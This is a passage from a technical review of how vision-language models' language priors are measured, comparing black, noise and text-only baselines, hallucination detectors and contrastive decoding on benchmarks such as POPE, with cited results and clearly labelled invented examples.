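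The paper reports a correlation of 0.37 between invented answers on black images and on noise, and concludes that its findings don't depend on the black image. That figure presumably refers to individual answers, because the nine pairs of rates in the table have a correlation of 0.83. The models therefore rank in a fairly similar order under both baselines, but the two often give different results on a particular question. At a correlation of 0.37, the result for one baseline accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the other.

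One of Hong and Quan's main conclusions, that larger models of the same generation show more *visual sycophancy*, does depend on the baseline. They use the term for cases where a model invents an answer even though the black image makes statements such as "The image is completely black" more probable and substantially shifts the model's output probabilities. With black images, the rate rises from 25.5% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 40.1% in the 72B version, but with noise it falls from 46.2% to 6.9%. The other pair of models supporting the conclusion, Llama-3.2-Vision at 11 and 90 billion parameters, also shows a rise with black images, from 34.3% to 48.0%, but the paper doesn't report noise results for the larger one.

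How the researchers scored refusals affected the result even more than whether they used black or noise images. Earlier versions of the paper counted many explicit refusals as invented answers and put visual sycophancy at 75.9% of all cases with black images. Correcting the scoring, without running any model again, lowered the figure to 28.1%. Using noise instead of black lowers it only to 21.5%.

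The baselines agree much better when they are compared by how far they move the model's output probabilities. For each question, Hong and Quan calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real-image run, averaged over the 30% of tokens where it was largest. The values for black and noise images correlate at 0.896. Some of this correlation arises because both divergences are measured from the same real-image probabilities. For example, if the photograph makes a model very confident of an unusual answer, almost any other input will give a large divergence. Two baselines can also move the probabilities equally far in different directions, one towards "no" and the other towards "I can't see an image".

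The comparison of black and noise images combines all the questions, so it doesn't show how much the baseline matters for object claims alone. On the POPE questions, the models invented answers to black images 43.8% of the time, about as often as on the other types of question. It is therefore plausible, but not certain, that switching from black to noise would make a similar difference on POPE.

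### Where the baseline hardly matters

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found close agreement between black and noise baselines in an activation-patching experiment. To test whether the vectors for a question's words contain enough visual information to answer it, they ran Qwen3-VL-4B with the real picture and saved those vectors. They then ran the model again with a black or noise image and copied the saved vectors into every layer. The table shows how often the model then answered correctly.

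| Question | Correct with noise | Correct with black |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn shapes: name, position and relation | 100% | 100% |
| COCO: position of one object | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| COCO: position of two objects relative to each other | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| COCO: name of an object | 81.9% | 91.7% |

The exception is the task closest to an object claim, with questions such as what a person in a photograph was holding. The model got about 14 more of the 144 pictures right with the black image than with noise. Salazar and colleagues found that the model normally reads an object's name directly from the visual tokens but reads relative positions from the words of the question. Noise in the visual tokens might therefore interfere more when the model has to name something. The gap may also depend on the form of the question, since accuracy with noise was 99.3% when the prompt listed the possible answers.

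This experiment demands less of the baseline than a two-run comparison does, because the copied vectors already contain evidence about the real image and the black or noise image only has to avoid overriding it. A text-only or blank-image run has no such evidence, so the model's reaction to the baseline can determine the answer.

The accuracy figures also leave out some strange outputs, because they compare only the probabilities of valid answers, such as "left" and "right". When the model received only noise and had to say where a shape was, its most probable next word was "now" in all 400 runs. With the copied vectors, it was "center" in 399 of 400. Restricting the answers probably makes the baselines look more alike than they would if the model could write anything.

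Two baselines can also agree and still be misleading about how the model works. The researchers repeated the test with pairs of real pictures that called for different answers. When they copied the word vectors from one picture into the run with the other, the model almost always named the object in the picture it was shown. It followed the copied vectors for none of the drawn shapes and only 3.3% of the photographs. With black and noise images, the same kind of vectors had been enough for the model to name the object in 82–100% of cases. The researchers conclude that the model can fall back on the words when the picture is useless, as it was in both baselines, but doesn't normally rely on them for this task.

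For object claims, the equivalent mistake would be to conclude that a model ignores photographs of kitchens because it answers "yes" when asked whether black, grey and noise images contain a refrigerator. The model may use the photograph when there is one and rely on its prior only when there isn't.

### When agreement is informative

Agreement between answers can hide large differences between baselines if the model is confident. In the invented kitchen example, replacing the text-only run with the black image lowers the log-odds of "yes" by 1.25, from 0.41 to −0.84, which changes the answer. If the text-only log-odds were 4 (a probability of 0.98), the same reduction would leave them at 2.75 (a probability of 0.94), and the answer would still be "yes". An experimenter who compared only answers would conclude that the baseline mattered only in the first case, although it had the same effect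 on the log-odds in both.

Similar log-odds across baselines are therefore better evidence than identical answers. Agreement is also stronger evidence when the baselines have different faults. Black, white and grey images all show an empty scene, so similar results from the three rule out little more than an effect of colour or brightness. Close agreement between a text-only run and a black image is more informative, because the text-only run has no picture at all, while the black image is a picture without a refrigerator. If the missing refrigerator lowered the log-odds substantially, the two results should differ, unless some fault of the text-only run happened to lower them by the same amount.

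An unrelated photograph is a useful additional baseline, but it also introduces new visual evidence. For MiniCPM-V-4.5, it was the only one of the four baselines that showed how little the contents of the road mattered. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, however, using a frame from another scenario changed the action more often than removing the image did, presumably because the model responded to the traffic in the new frame.

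Disagreement between baselines is easier to interpret if the experimenter knows what each one adds. If a model answers "yes" to the refrigerator question in a text-only run and "no" with black, white and grey images, the likely reason is that it detects no refrigerator in them. If it answers "no" only with the black image, it may be reacting to darkness. If it answers "no" in the text-only run and "yes" with all the blank images, having any image may make it more likely to answer "yes".

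### Votes and averages

Since every baseline has faults, one option is to combine several. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, for example, takes the most common answer across four. Voting works well if each baseline is right more often than not and their errors are independent. Three independent baselines that each identify the model's prior answer 70% of the time would produce a correct majority 78.4% of the time. If their errors were always identical, the majority would be right only 70% of the time. If each baseline was right 40% of the time and their errors were independent, voting would lower the rate to 35.2%.

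For questions about objects, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because blank and noise images all make "no" a more likely answer. The outcome then depends on how many blank images the experimenter includes. The table extends the kitchen example, assuming that white and grey images give the same probability of "yes" as the black one.

| Baselines combined (invented numbers) | Votes for "yes" | Votes for "no" | Average P(yes) |
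|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only, black, noised | 2 | 1 | 0.55 |
| The same and white | 2 | 2 | 0.49 |
| The same, white and grey | 2 | 3 | 0.45 |

The model is the same in every row, but its supposed prior changes from "yes" to "no" depending on the baseline. Averaging the probabilities across baselines doesn't solve this, because the average gives each baseline equal weight, even if some largely repeat others.

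Zhang and colleagues tested a combination of two baselines without pictures, one that removes the image and one that replaces it with a placeholder. They used these to correct LLaVA-1.5's answers on MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions about perception and reasoning, with two methods. One divides by the baseline's probabilities, as described above, and the other subtracts the baseline's scores during generation. The table shows total scores on the parts of MME they used. Without correction, the 7B model scored 891.2 and the 13B model 928.8.

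| Model and method | Image removed | Placeholder | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, division | 952.5 | 932.6 | 860.8 |
| 7B, subtraction | 893.0 | 947.5 | 966.1 |
| 13B, division | 923.3 | 941.2 | 889.6 |
| 13B, subtraction | 929.0 | 1,021.4 | 918.1 |

The combination did better than either baseline alone in one case and worse than both in the other three. The researchers call it promising for subtraction, but that holds only for the 7B model.

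The low scores for division are surprising. For that method the researchers averaged the two baseline probabilities, so the threshold for "yes" lies between the two baselines' thresholds. Whenever both baselines lead to the same corrected answer, the average does too. The average can score below both only if it gives the same answer as the worse baseline on most of the questions where they differ. Random variation in how the model generated its answers may also have contributed.

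Reporting each baseline separately keeps information that a vote discards. In the kitchen example, the log-odds ratio is 0.18 for the text-only run, −0.39 for the black image and 0.50 for the noised one. Their average, 0.10, doesn't match the result of any run. The range shows that the data aren't enough to determine how much of the claim to attribute to the prior.

When a model is asked whether an image contains a refrigerator, a "yes" on every baseline is more informative than a "no" on every baseline. If the model answers "yes" for black, white and grey images and in a text-only run, the wording of the question is probably enough to produce that answer, because none of these inputs shows a refrigerator. The experimenter still has to ask about other objects with the same baselines, since a model that also answers "yes" about a giraffe may just tend to answer "yes".

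## Measuring the prior behind single objects in yes/no answers and captions

An experimenter can separate a model's general bias towards "yes" from its expectation about a particular object by running the same baseline with objects that suit a scene and objects that don't. The question has to name the scene, which POPE's questions don't do. The table shows invented text-only results for three models asked "Is there a refrigerator in this kitchen?" and "Is there a giraffe in this kitchen?"

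| Model (invented numbers) | P(yes), refrigerator | P(yes), giraffe | Log-odds, refrigerator | Log-odds, giraffe | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.86 | 2.20 | 1.82 | 2.01 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.41 | −3.89 | −2.15 | 3.49 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.22 | 2.20 | −1.27 | 0.47 | 3.46 |

Models B and C favour the refrigerator over the giraffe by almost the same amount, while model A hardly distinguishes the two. Asking only about the refrigerator would hide this, because A and C would seem to have equally strong priors and B would seem to have none. B and C differ in their general leaning towards "yes". The average over objects roughly measures this leaning, but it also depends on the choice of objects, since adding more exotic animals would lower it for any model with a sensible prior.

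Taking the difference also cancels any change that a baseline makes equally to the log-odds of every object. Suppose a black picture lowers both of model C's log-odds by 3 because it contains neither object. The model now answers "no" to both questions, but the difference is still 3.46. A real model may not react equally to every object, so the experimenter should compare the difference across several baselines.

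An error in extracting a model's answers can look like a bias in the model. Jayakumar and Thilak examined one such error, reading the wrong vocabulary entries. It raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's apparent share of "yes" answers on POPE's adversarial questions from 45% to 76%. It also widened the apparent gap in "yes" answers between the absent objects of the adversarial version and those of the random version from 9 to 23 percentage points.

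### Covering, noising and swapping the object

*Seeing without Looking* tested seven open models on 300 POPE questions, 149 of them about objects that were present. The researchers replaced photographs with a black picture (the paper's "no-image" condition), blackened half or three quarters of each photograph, and mixed photographs with random noise that made up 50% or 75% of the result. The table shows each model's accuracy.

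| Model | Original | All black | Half black | Three quarters black | 50% noise | 75% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 50% | 87% | 81% | 89% | 60% |
| InternVL3-8B | 98% | 50% | 86% | 80% | 93% | 71% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97% | 50% | 86% | 78% | 91% | 71% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94% | 57% | 89% | 80% | 78% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95% | 50% | 87% | 77% | 90% | 65% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94% | 50% | 87% | 76% | 90% | 72% |
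| Molmo-7B-D | 95% | 51% | 85% | 77% | 92% | 75% |

The researchers take the near-chance results on black pictures to confirm that the models depend on visual input, but these results provide little evidence about the prior. In a version that also offered the answer "unknown", LLaVA-1.5 and the three Qwen3-VL models answered "no" to all 300 questions about the black picture. Molmo answered "yes" once, and InternVL3 chose "unknown" for 11% of the questions and "no" for the rest. "No" is correct for a black picture, so these answers don't show whether the models associate some objects with photographs more than others.

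Gemma-3 was the exception, answering "yes" to 36.2% of the questions about present objects and 36.4% of those about absent ones. The picture was always black and the model always chose its most probable answer, so whether it said "yes" presumably depended on the object's name. Its apparent preference for some names didn't help it identify which objects the original photographs had contained. The rate of "yes" answers for each name would show whether it favours common objects.

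With 75% noise, Qwen3-VL-32B also chose "unknown" for 81% of the questions and Gemma-3 for 78%, but neither ever chose it for the black picture. These two models probably treat the black picture as an image without objects and the noise as one they can't read. The other five models chose "unknown" for at most 16% of the noised pictures.

*Seeing without Looking* reports that accuracy fell surprisingly little when part of the photograph was covered. In the paper's supplement, with three quarters of the picture black, LLaVA-1.5 still answered "yes" for 61% of the present objects and only 5% of the absent ones. The visible quarter must therefore have contained useful evidence, so the small drop in accuracy doesn't mean that the language prior supplied the remaining correct answers.

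The paper began with the finding that randomly deleting three quarters of the visual tokens lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-4B by only about 3 points, whereas blackening three quarters of the picture lowered it by 18. The remaining tokens come from all over the picture, and the encoder has already mixed information between patches, so the small loss is better evidence that visual tokens are redundant than that the prior is strong.

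To test the evidence for a particular object, the researchers used only questions about objects that were present. They located each object automatically, then blacked out either its exact shape or a rectangular box around it. They also had Gemini 3 replace the object with an unrelated one, and 117 of the resulting pictures passed manual checks. The table shows how often the models still said that the original object was there. The last column shows how often they answered "yes" about absent objects in unedited photographs, in the version with the "unknown" option.

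| Model | Original | Outline black | Box black | Object swapped | Absent object, unedited photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% | 3% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% | 2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% | 1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% | 4% |
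| Molmo-7B-D | 94% | 67% | 46% | Not reported | 5% |

A black outline preserves the object's shape, so a model may still recognise a refrigerator from its silhouette. A black box hides the shape, but a refrigerator could still be behind it, so "yes" may be a reasonable guess. The swap is the best test of the three because another object visibly occupies the space, which makes "no" the correct answer. The models still answered "yes" 27–63% of the time.

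A general tendency to say "yes" can't explain those answers, since the same models rarely said "yes" about absent objects in ordinary photographs. The rest of the scene probably made the original object seem likely, which would be an image prior. The editing may also have left traces of the object or made the picture harder to read. Asking about other absent objects in the edited pictures would show whether editing alone makes "yes" more common.

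The paper also reports the margin ln *p*(yes) − ln *p*(no) for questions about present objects. The margin averaged 4.56 with the original photographs, 2.20 with the outline blackened, 1.14 with the box blackened, 1.05 after the swap and −0.14 with an all-black picture. Editing therefore weakened many "yes" answers without reversing them. The −0.14 average is hard to reconcile with models that always answered "no" to the black picture, and may come from a different model or prompt. Since the paper gives no margins for absent objects, these averages can't distinguish a general leaning toward one answer from an expectation about the particular object.

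In a final test, the researchers asked the model for a list of likely objects and checked where the original object's name ranked among the candidates for the first token of the reply. Its median rank was 85 with the original photographs and 458 after the swap. They interpret the low rank as a sign that the model represents the object only weakly. But a reply can begin with any of several objects or with an ordinary word such as "The", so most objects will rank low at that position even if the model recognises them. In free text, the probability of an object word has to be measured at the position where the word occurs.

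### Feeding a caption back

The usual procedure starts with a caption that the model has written for the real photograph. The experimenter keeps this caption fixed and feeds it back twice, once with the photograph and once with the baseline. At each position, the model receives the same preceding words and computes a probability for the next word in the caption. For the word at position *t*, the difference in log-probability is

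$$D_t = \ln p(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}) - \ln p(y_t \mid v_B, x, y_{<t})$$

where $v_B$ is the baseline, $x$ the prompt and $y_{<t}$ the caption so far. If a word consists of several tokens, the experimenter adds their log-probabilities. Fixing the caption makes the two runs comparable, because otherwise they would soon contain different sentences.

The earlier words of the caption also leak information from the photograph into the text-only run, because the model wrote them while it had the photograph. After "a kitchen with a stove", for example, "refrigerator" is likely even without the picture. The run therefore measures the prior given the caption so far, not the prior given only a prompt such as "Describe the image."

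Suppose the model could describe the same kitchen in two ways, with the refrigerator mentioned early or late.

| Caption (invented numbers) | P(refrigerator) with photograph | P(refrigerator), text-only | Ratio | $D_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A refrigerator stands beside a stove in a kitchen" | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| "A kitchen with a stove, a sink and a refrigerator" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

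By the ratio, the prior accounts for 1% of the word in the first caption and 80% in the second, although the photograph and the object are the same. In the second caption, the photograph mostly influences an earlier word. If "kitchen" had a probability of 0.30 with the photograph and 0.005 without it, its log-probability difference would be 4.09. Once the caption contains "kitchen", the text-only run has that information too.

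Suppose the model hallucinates the refrigerator because of an image prior. With a yes/no question, the error can look like a misreading of the image, but in the second caption it looks like a language prior because the words still indicate the scene when the image is gone. Even when the refrigerator is really there, a high text-only probability doesn't show that the model ignored it, since the image and the text could each have been enough to make the model say it was there.

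Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, give a real example of such a leak. LLaVA described a man who was probably a chef standing in a kitchen. The earlier words in the caption made "kitchen" very likely even without the image. They call this effect *contextual pressure*. It also occurs within words and phrases. For example, "Peanut bu" makes the rest of "butter" easy to predict.

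*When Words Speak Louder than Images* measures how much relevant visual information is already in the text around a missing word. Annotators listed the visual details relevant to the word and counted how many the sentence mentioned. The share mentioned is the sentence's *cross-modal coverage*. A high value would mean that a text-only run still has much of the relevant information.

Small changes in wording also matter. The researchers reworded 100 captions for each of five models, for example by changing "holding up to her" to "holding in front of her". They kept only versions that weakened the text-only preference for the wrong word without changing coverage. In some cases, the model also changed its answer when given the image. Because the researchers selected the captions this way, the test shows that such changes happen, but not how often. A result for one caption may therefore not hold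 for a paraphrase.

### Letting the model write freely

The experimenter can avoid the leak by letting the model write its own captions under the baseline. In the kitchen example, 12 of 1,000 text-only captions might mention a refrigerator, which gives an estimate of 1.2% for how often the prompt alone leads the model to mention one. This rate is much lower than the 0.40 in the second caption because few of the free captions would describe a kitchen. It also covers a whole caption, so it isn't directly comparable with the probability of a word at one position.

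The 1.2% shows that the model rarely mentions refrigerators by default, and the 0.40 shows that it becomes much more likely to mention one after listing a kitchen, a stove and a sink. Neither number explains why the model wrote "kitchen" in the first place.

Caption results also depend heavily on how a model responds to the baseline. *Seeing without Looking* had models describe the all-black picture and scored the captions against the objects in the original photographs. Gemma-3 mentioned at least one object absent from the photograph in 99.9% of captions, Qwen3-VL-8B in 95.5% and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.1%. InternVL3 and Molmo scored zero, but they also mentioned none of the objects in the photographs, so they may have named no objects at all. The researchers warn that the extreme values may come from the models' writing habits or from the scoring.

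Favero and colleagues found that captions written without the image often had little in common with those written with it. They needed comparable captions for training, so they kept the first sentence from the run with the image and let the model continue without the image. This is a compromise for measuring a prior because the first sentence still carries information about the scene, though the later sentences add nothing new from the photograph.

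An experimenter can also keep the object word the same and vary the text before it. For example, the text-only probability of "refrigerator" after "The image shows a" could serve as a reference for its probability after "The image shows a kitchen with a". The difference would measure how much the word "kitchen" adds. Repeating the comparison with "giraffe" would show whether the longer opening also makes unrelated nouns more likely.

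### Does the image matter less as a caption grows?

Favero and colleagues used fixed captions to follow LLaVA's dependence on the image from one token to the next. They compared the next-token probabilities with the image, $p_i$, and without it, $q_i$, using the Hellinger distance:

$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no possible tokens in common. On COCO photographs, the average distance fell as the captions grew, at a fitted rate of 0.016 per token, which would halve it about every 43 tokens. After about 30 tokens, the model's most likely next token was usually the same with and without the image. Hallucinated objects became more common over the same stretch.

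Favero and colleagues conclude that the image's influence fades and that the model increasingly relies on its language prior. But the leak could also make the distance fall. After 30 tokens, the caption contains much of what the model found in the photograph, so the text-only run can make similar predictions even if the image influences the model as strongly as before. They acknowledge that a small distance is harmless if the caption already contains all the relevant information.

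Their test on POPE is better evidence of fading. They placed extra instructions, such as how they would score the reply, between the image and the answer. These instructions contained nothing about the photograph, yet the accuracy of the 7B model fell from 64.9% to 55.6% and that of the 13B model from 63.8% to 57.9%. But the instructions may also have made the models more likely to answer "yes", which both already did for about 84% of the questions with the shorter prompt. These were early LLaVA models, so the effect may differ in size in current ones.

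To test what causes fading in captions, an experimenter could replace the early sentences with neutral text of the same length. If the distance rises again, the original sentences had made the image redundant. If it stays low, the fading is more likely due to the greater separation from the image.

### Image-positive and image-negative words

Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-Negative Tokens*, sorted the tokens of captions by how much they depended on the image. They used a heavily noised picture as the baseline, at step 900 of 1,000, and calculated

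$$d(y_t) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(y_t) - p_{\text{noise}}(y_t)}{\max\left[p_{\text{real}}(y_t),\, p_{\text{noise}}(y_t)\right]}$$

A token is *image-positive* if *d* is at least 0.25, which means noising the picture makes the token at least a quarter less likely. It is *image-negative* if *d* is below −0.25, which means noising makes it more likely, and *image-invariant* if *d* is in between.

The kitchen example shows how the leak affects this classification. If the noised picture gave the same probabilities as the text-only run, the early "refrigerator" would have *d* = 0.99 and be image-positive, while the late one would have *d* = 0.20 and be image-invariant. A similar change can occur within a single name. In one of the paper's captions, mentioning a Nintendo Wii console, only the first token of "Nintendo" and the word "console" depended on the image. The tokens in between followed almost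 automatically from the preceding text.

Shen and colleagues applied the measure to descriptions of 500 COCO photographs by a fine-tuned version of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Most hallucinated objects were image-invariant, but so were most real ones, so invariance alone doesn't identify a hallucination. They still attribute the image-invariant hallucinations mainly to text generation rather than poor vision. As further evidence, they report that about 95% of hallucinations were within three tokens of an image-invariant token, while about half were within three tokens of an image-positive one.

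The difference may only reflect how common each group is. If 40% of all tokens were image-invariant and scattered at random, about 95% of words would have at least one image-invariant token among their six nearest neighbours. If 11% were image-positive and also scattered at random, about half of words would have an image-positive neighbour. Comparing these results with the neighbours of real objects would show whether hallucinations are unusual in this respect.

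The researchers then trained models with more weight on either image-negative or image-positive tokens. Emphasising image-negative tokens reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mentioned an absent object from 54.2% to 51.2% on one training set and from 57.0% to 48.8% on another. Emphasising image-positive tokens raised the share to 56.8% on the first set but lowered it to 52.2% on the second. The labels therefore don't reliably identify which tokens increase hallucination when a model is trained on them.

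### Hallucination detectors with a blank image

Feeding a caption back with a blank image can also test hallucination detectors. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined seven detectors that score each object word using signals from the VLM itself. Two use only output probabilities. The other five use internal vectors or attention. For example, SVAR adds up a word's attention to the visual tokens, and PAS adds up its attention to earlier words of the caption.

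The researchers first tried a detector that scores a word only by its position in the caption, ignoring the image and the caption's meaning, because later objects are more often hallucinated. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position divided by caption length gave a hallucinated object a higher score than a real one 84.6% of the time, compared with 81.4% for SVAR and 83.4% for PAS. For Qwen3-VL-8B, position did worse than SVAR, at 74.2% compared with 79.3%.

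They then kept the original captions and labels but replaced every photograph with a uniform grey image. A detector that checks words against the photograph should fall to chance. The two detectors based on output probabilities and one based on the visual tokens' vectors fell to chance or close to it. But SVAR and PAS kept nearly all their performance on InstructBLIP and both LLaVA-1.5 models, so the photograph's content can't have contributed much to their results.

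The caption still contains information about the photograph, so this doesn't yet show that SVAR and PAS rely on position. Chen and colleagues therefore deleted the sentences before an object, which moved it to an earlier position, and compared the effect with that of replacing those sentences with neutral text. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 93% of the fall in SVAR's score and 98% of the fall in PAS's. When they asked the model to describe the smallest or least obvious objects first, hallucinations occurred earlier and both detectors' performance fell almost to chance.

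SVAR and PAS are therefore poor evidence that one of these older models used the image when naming an object. A user who relied on them might trust a hallucination because it came early in the caption. The result doesn't hold for every VLM, since the grey image reduced SVAR's performance on Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and PAS's on InternVL2-8B. Failing with a grey image doesn't prove that a detector is reliable, because the unusual input may have disrupted the signals it uses.

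Chen and colleagues also used the grey image to sort the hallucinations, calling one language-based if the model still predicted the same object at that point in the caption. The detectors with access to the model's internals clearly beat those that use only output probabilities on this group, but had no consistent advantage on the rest.

The leak may explain part of this pattern. An object named late in the original caption follows more of its words, so the model is more likely to predict it again with a grey image. The language-based group may therefore contain more late objects, which favours detectors that rely on position. Comparing hallucinated and real objects at the same positions would remove that advantage.

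## Whether subtracting the baseline removes hallucinations

If a baseline run isolates the language prior that causes hallucinations, subtracting its scores from those of the real-image run should remove them. Contrastive decoding performs this subtraction, so its results might seem to show how well a baseline captures the prior. Leng and colleagues, who use a noised image as the baseline, score each candidate token *y* as

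$$s(y) = (1+\alpha)\,\mathrm{logit}_\theta(y \mid v, x, y_{<t}) - \alpha\,\mathrm{logit}_\theta(y \mid v_B, x, y_{<t})$$

where $v_B$ is the baseline and *α* sets the strength of the subtraction. They set *α* to 1, which doubles the real-image logits and subtracts the baseline logits.

The noised run also gives high scores to words that are simply good grammar, and penalising those could let an absurd word win. The researchers therefore keep only plausible tokens, whose real-image probability is at least a fraction *β* of the highest one:

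$$p_{\text{real}}(y) \ge \beta \max_w p_{\text{real}}(w)$$

They set *β* to 0.1. The table shows an invented example with *α* = 1, in which a model answers whether a kitchen contains a refrigerator.

| Scores (invented numbers) | Yes | No | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 2.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Noise baseline | 3.0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| After subtracting noise | 1.0 | 1.5 | No |
| Black baseline | 0.5 | 2.5 | No |
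| After subtracting black | 3.5 | −0.5 | Yes |

Suppose a model wrongly answers "yes" when asked whether a photo of a kitchen shows a refrigerator. Subtracting the noise baseline, which favors "yes", corrects the hallucination, while subtracting the black-image baseline, which favors "no", strengthens it by raising the score of "yes" relative to "no".

With *m* for the log-odds of "yes", the subtraction gives

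$$m_{\text{new}} = m_{\text{real}} + \alpha\,(m_{\text{real}} - m_{\text{base}})$$

At *α* = 1, the answer is "yes" whenever $m_{\text{real}}$ is greater than half of $m_{\text{base}}$. But if "yes" and "no" are the only candidates and *β* is 0.1, the plausibility rule discards the weaker answer when the other is more than ten times as likely (log-odds above 2.30), so subtraction can't reverse the stronger answer.

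### Gains over random sampling

In 2023, Leng and colleagues reported gains on POPE of up to 5.8 points in accuracy and 7.4 in F1. They compared their method with direct sampling, in which the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. With direct sampling, a model that gives "no" a probability of 0.9 still answers "yes" one time in ten.

Ren and colleagues subtract a text-only run in their method, NoLan, and apply no plausibility rule. The simpler version sets *α* to 1. The other, NoLan-Plus, sets it separately for each token, based on how far apart the two runs are:

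$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{real}} \parallel P_{\text{base}}) + D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{base}} \parallel P_{\text{real}})\big], \qquad \alpha = 0.8\,\big[1 + \tanh(1/\gamma)\big]$$

The strength approaches 1.6 when the runs nearly agree and 0.8 when they differ greatly, because agreement is taken as a sign of reliance on the prior. On POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B got wrong, the two divergences averaged 0.46 and 0.28, compared with 1.20 and 0.58 on those it got right. With these averages, the formula gives strengths of 1.59 for the wrong answers and 1.45 for the right ones, so the adjustment is small. It also has little effect when the runs nearly agree, because the subtraction multiplies *α* by the difference between them. If both runs give "yes" the same log-odds, no value of *α* changes the answer.

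NoLan-Plus raised accuracy on POPE by up to 6.45 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 7.21 for Qwen-VL-7B. On MMHal-Bench, which has open-ended questions, it lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate from 76% to 68%. These comparisons also use direct sampling.

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, would have been a harder comparison for NoLan than direct sampling. Over POPE's three versions and three image collections, LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 79.8% with direct sampling and 85.0% with NoLan-Plus. Yin and colleagues' greedy results for the same nine sets average 84.8%. Set-ups may differ between papers, but greedy decoding seems to give this model nearly all of NoLan's gain without a baseline run.

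The next table breaks down results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the random version with COCO photographs. The NoLan figures come from Ren and colleagues, and the rest come from Leng and colleagues. The rate at which the model answered "yes" to each kind of question can be calculated from precision and recall.

| Decoding | Accuracy | "Yes" for present objects | "Yes" for absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
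| Direct sampling | 83.3% | 72.8% | 6.2% |
| Direct sampling, noise subtracted | 87.7% | 83.3% | 7.8% |
| Greedy | 87.1% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| Greedy, noise subtracted | 88.5% | 84.6% | 7.6% |
| NoLan-Plus | 87.0% | 76.1% | 2.1% |

NoLan-Plus gives almost the same results as greedy decoding here. One likely reason is that subtraction makes the model more confident. If the text-only run gives "yes" and "no" equal probability (log-odds of zero), subtracting it at *α* = 1 doubles the real-image log-odds. A "yes" probability of 0.73 becomes 0.88, so the most probable answer stays the same and sampling picks it more often. Text-only accuracy on these questions was 47.6%, close to chance, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove that the model was undecided on each question.

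The plausibility rule has a similar effect by itself. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B gives "yes" a probability of 8.8% and "no" 91.2% when asked about a cell phone that isn't in the picture. The ratio is 0.096, below the threshold of 0.1, so the rule removes "yes", leaving only "no" to sample. On the adversarial version with photographs from GQA, another image collection, the rule alone raised accuracy from 75.1% to 76.3%, and adding the subtraction raised it only to 76.4%. On the random version, the rule accounted for just over half of the gain.

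### More "yes" answers

With greedy decoding, subtracting the noised run raised accuracy in the table by 1.4 points but more than tripled the rate of hallucinated objects. Accuracy rose because LLaVA-1.5 misses far more objects than it invents, and the subtraction made it say "yes" more often. Yin and colleagues attribute the extra "yes" answers to the model missing objects in the noised run. This makes it lean towards "no" in that run, so subtracting the run pushes the final answer towards "yes".

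The effect on accuracy therefore depends on whether the model favored "yes" or "no" before subtraction. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to only 39.2% of the questions in COCO's random version, and subtraction raised its accuracy. On GQA's adversarial version it answered "yes" to 54.0%. Subtraction raised that share to 63.3% and lowered accuracy.

Yin and colleagues used two controls without a baseline run to test whether a general push towards "yes" would do as well as subtracting the baseline. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy with greedy decoding.

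| Method | COCO, random | COCO, adversarial | GQA, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 87.1% | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| Noise subtracted | 88.6% | 81.9% | 78.0% |
| "Answer Yes if possible" | 87.6% | 83.7% | 80.5% |
| Close calls become "yes" | 89.6% | 83.6% | 76.4% |

Neither control can be used to distinguish hallucinations from correct answers. Yet where subtraction improved results, changing narrow "no" answers to "yes" improved them more. Whether subtraction also does something more useful remains an open question.

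A newer model shows the same shift with a text-only baseline. NoLan-Plus raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 83.7% to 88.6%, but the share of absent objects for which the model answered "yes" rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. A move towards greedy decoding can't explain that rise. Under greedy decoding, the model answers "yes" only when the probability of "yes" is above one half, so if it answers "yes" for 0.5% of absent objects under sampling, it can do so for at most about 1% under greedy decoding.

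InstructBLIP is an exception. On COCO's adversarial version, noise subtraction lowered the model's rate of "yes" answers about absent objects from 27.3% to 20.3% and left the rate for present objects almost unchanged. But Leng and colleagues compared noise subtraction with direct sampling, so the plausibility rule may account for some or all of the improvement.

### Does the shift depend on whether the model is hallucinating?

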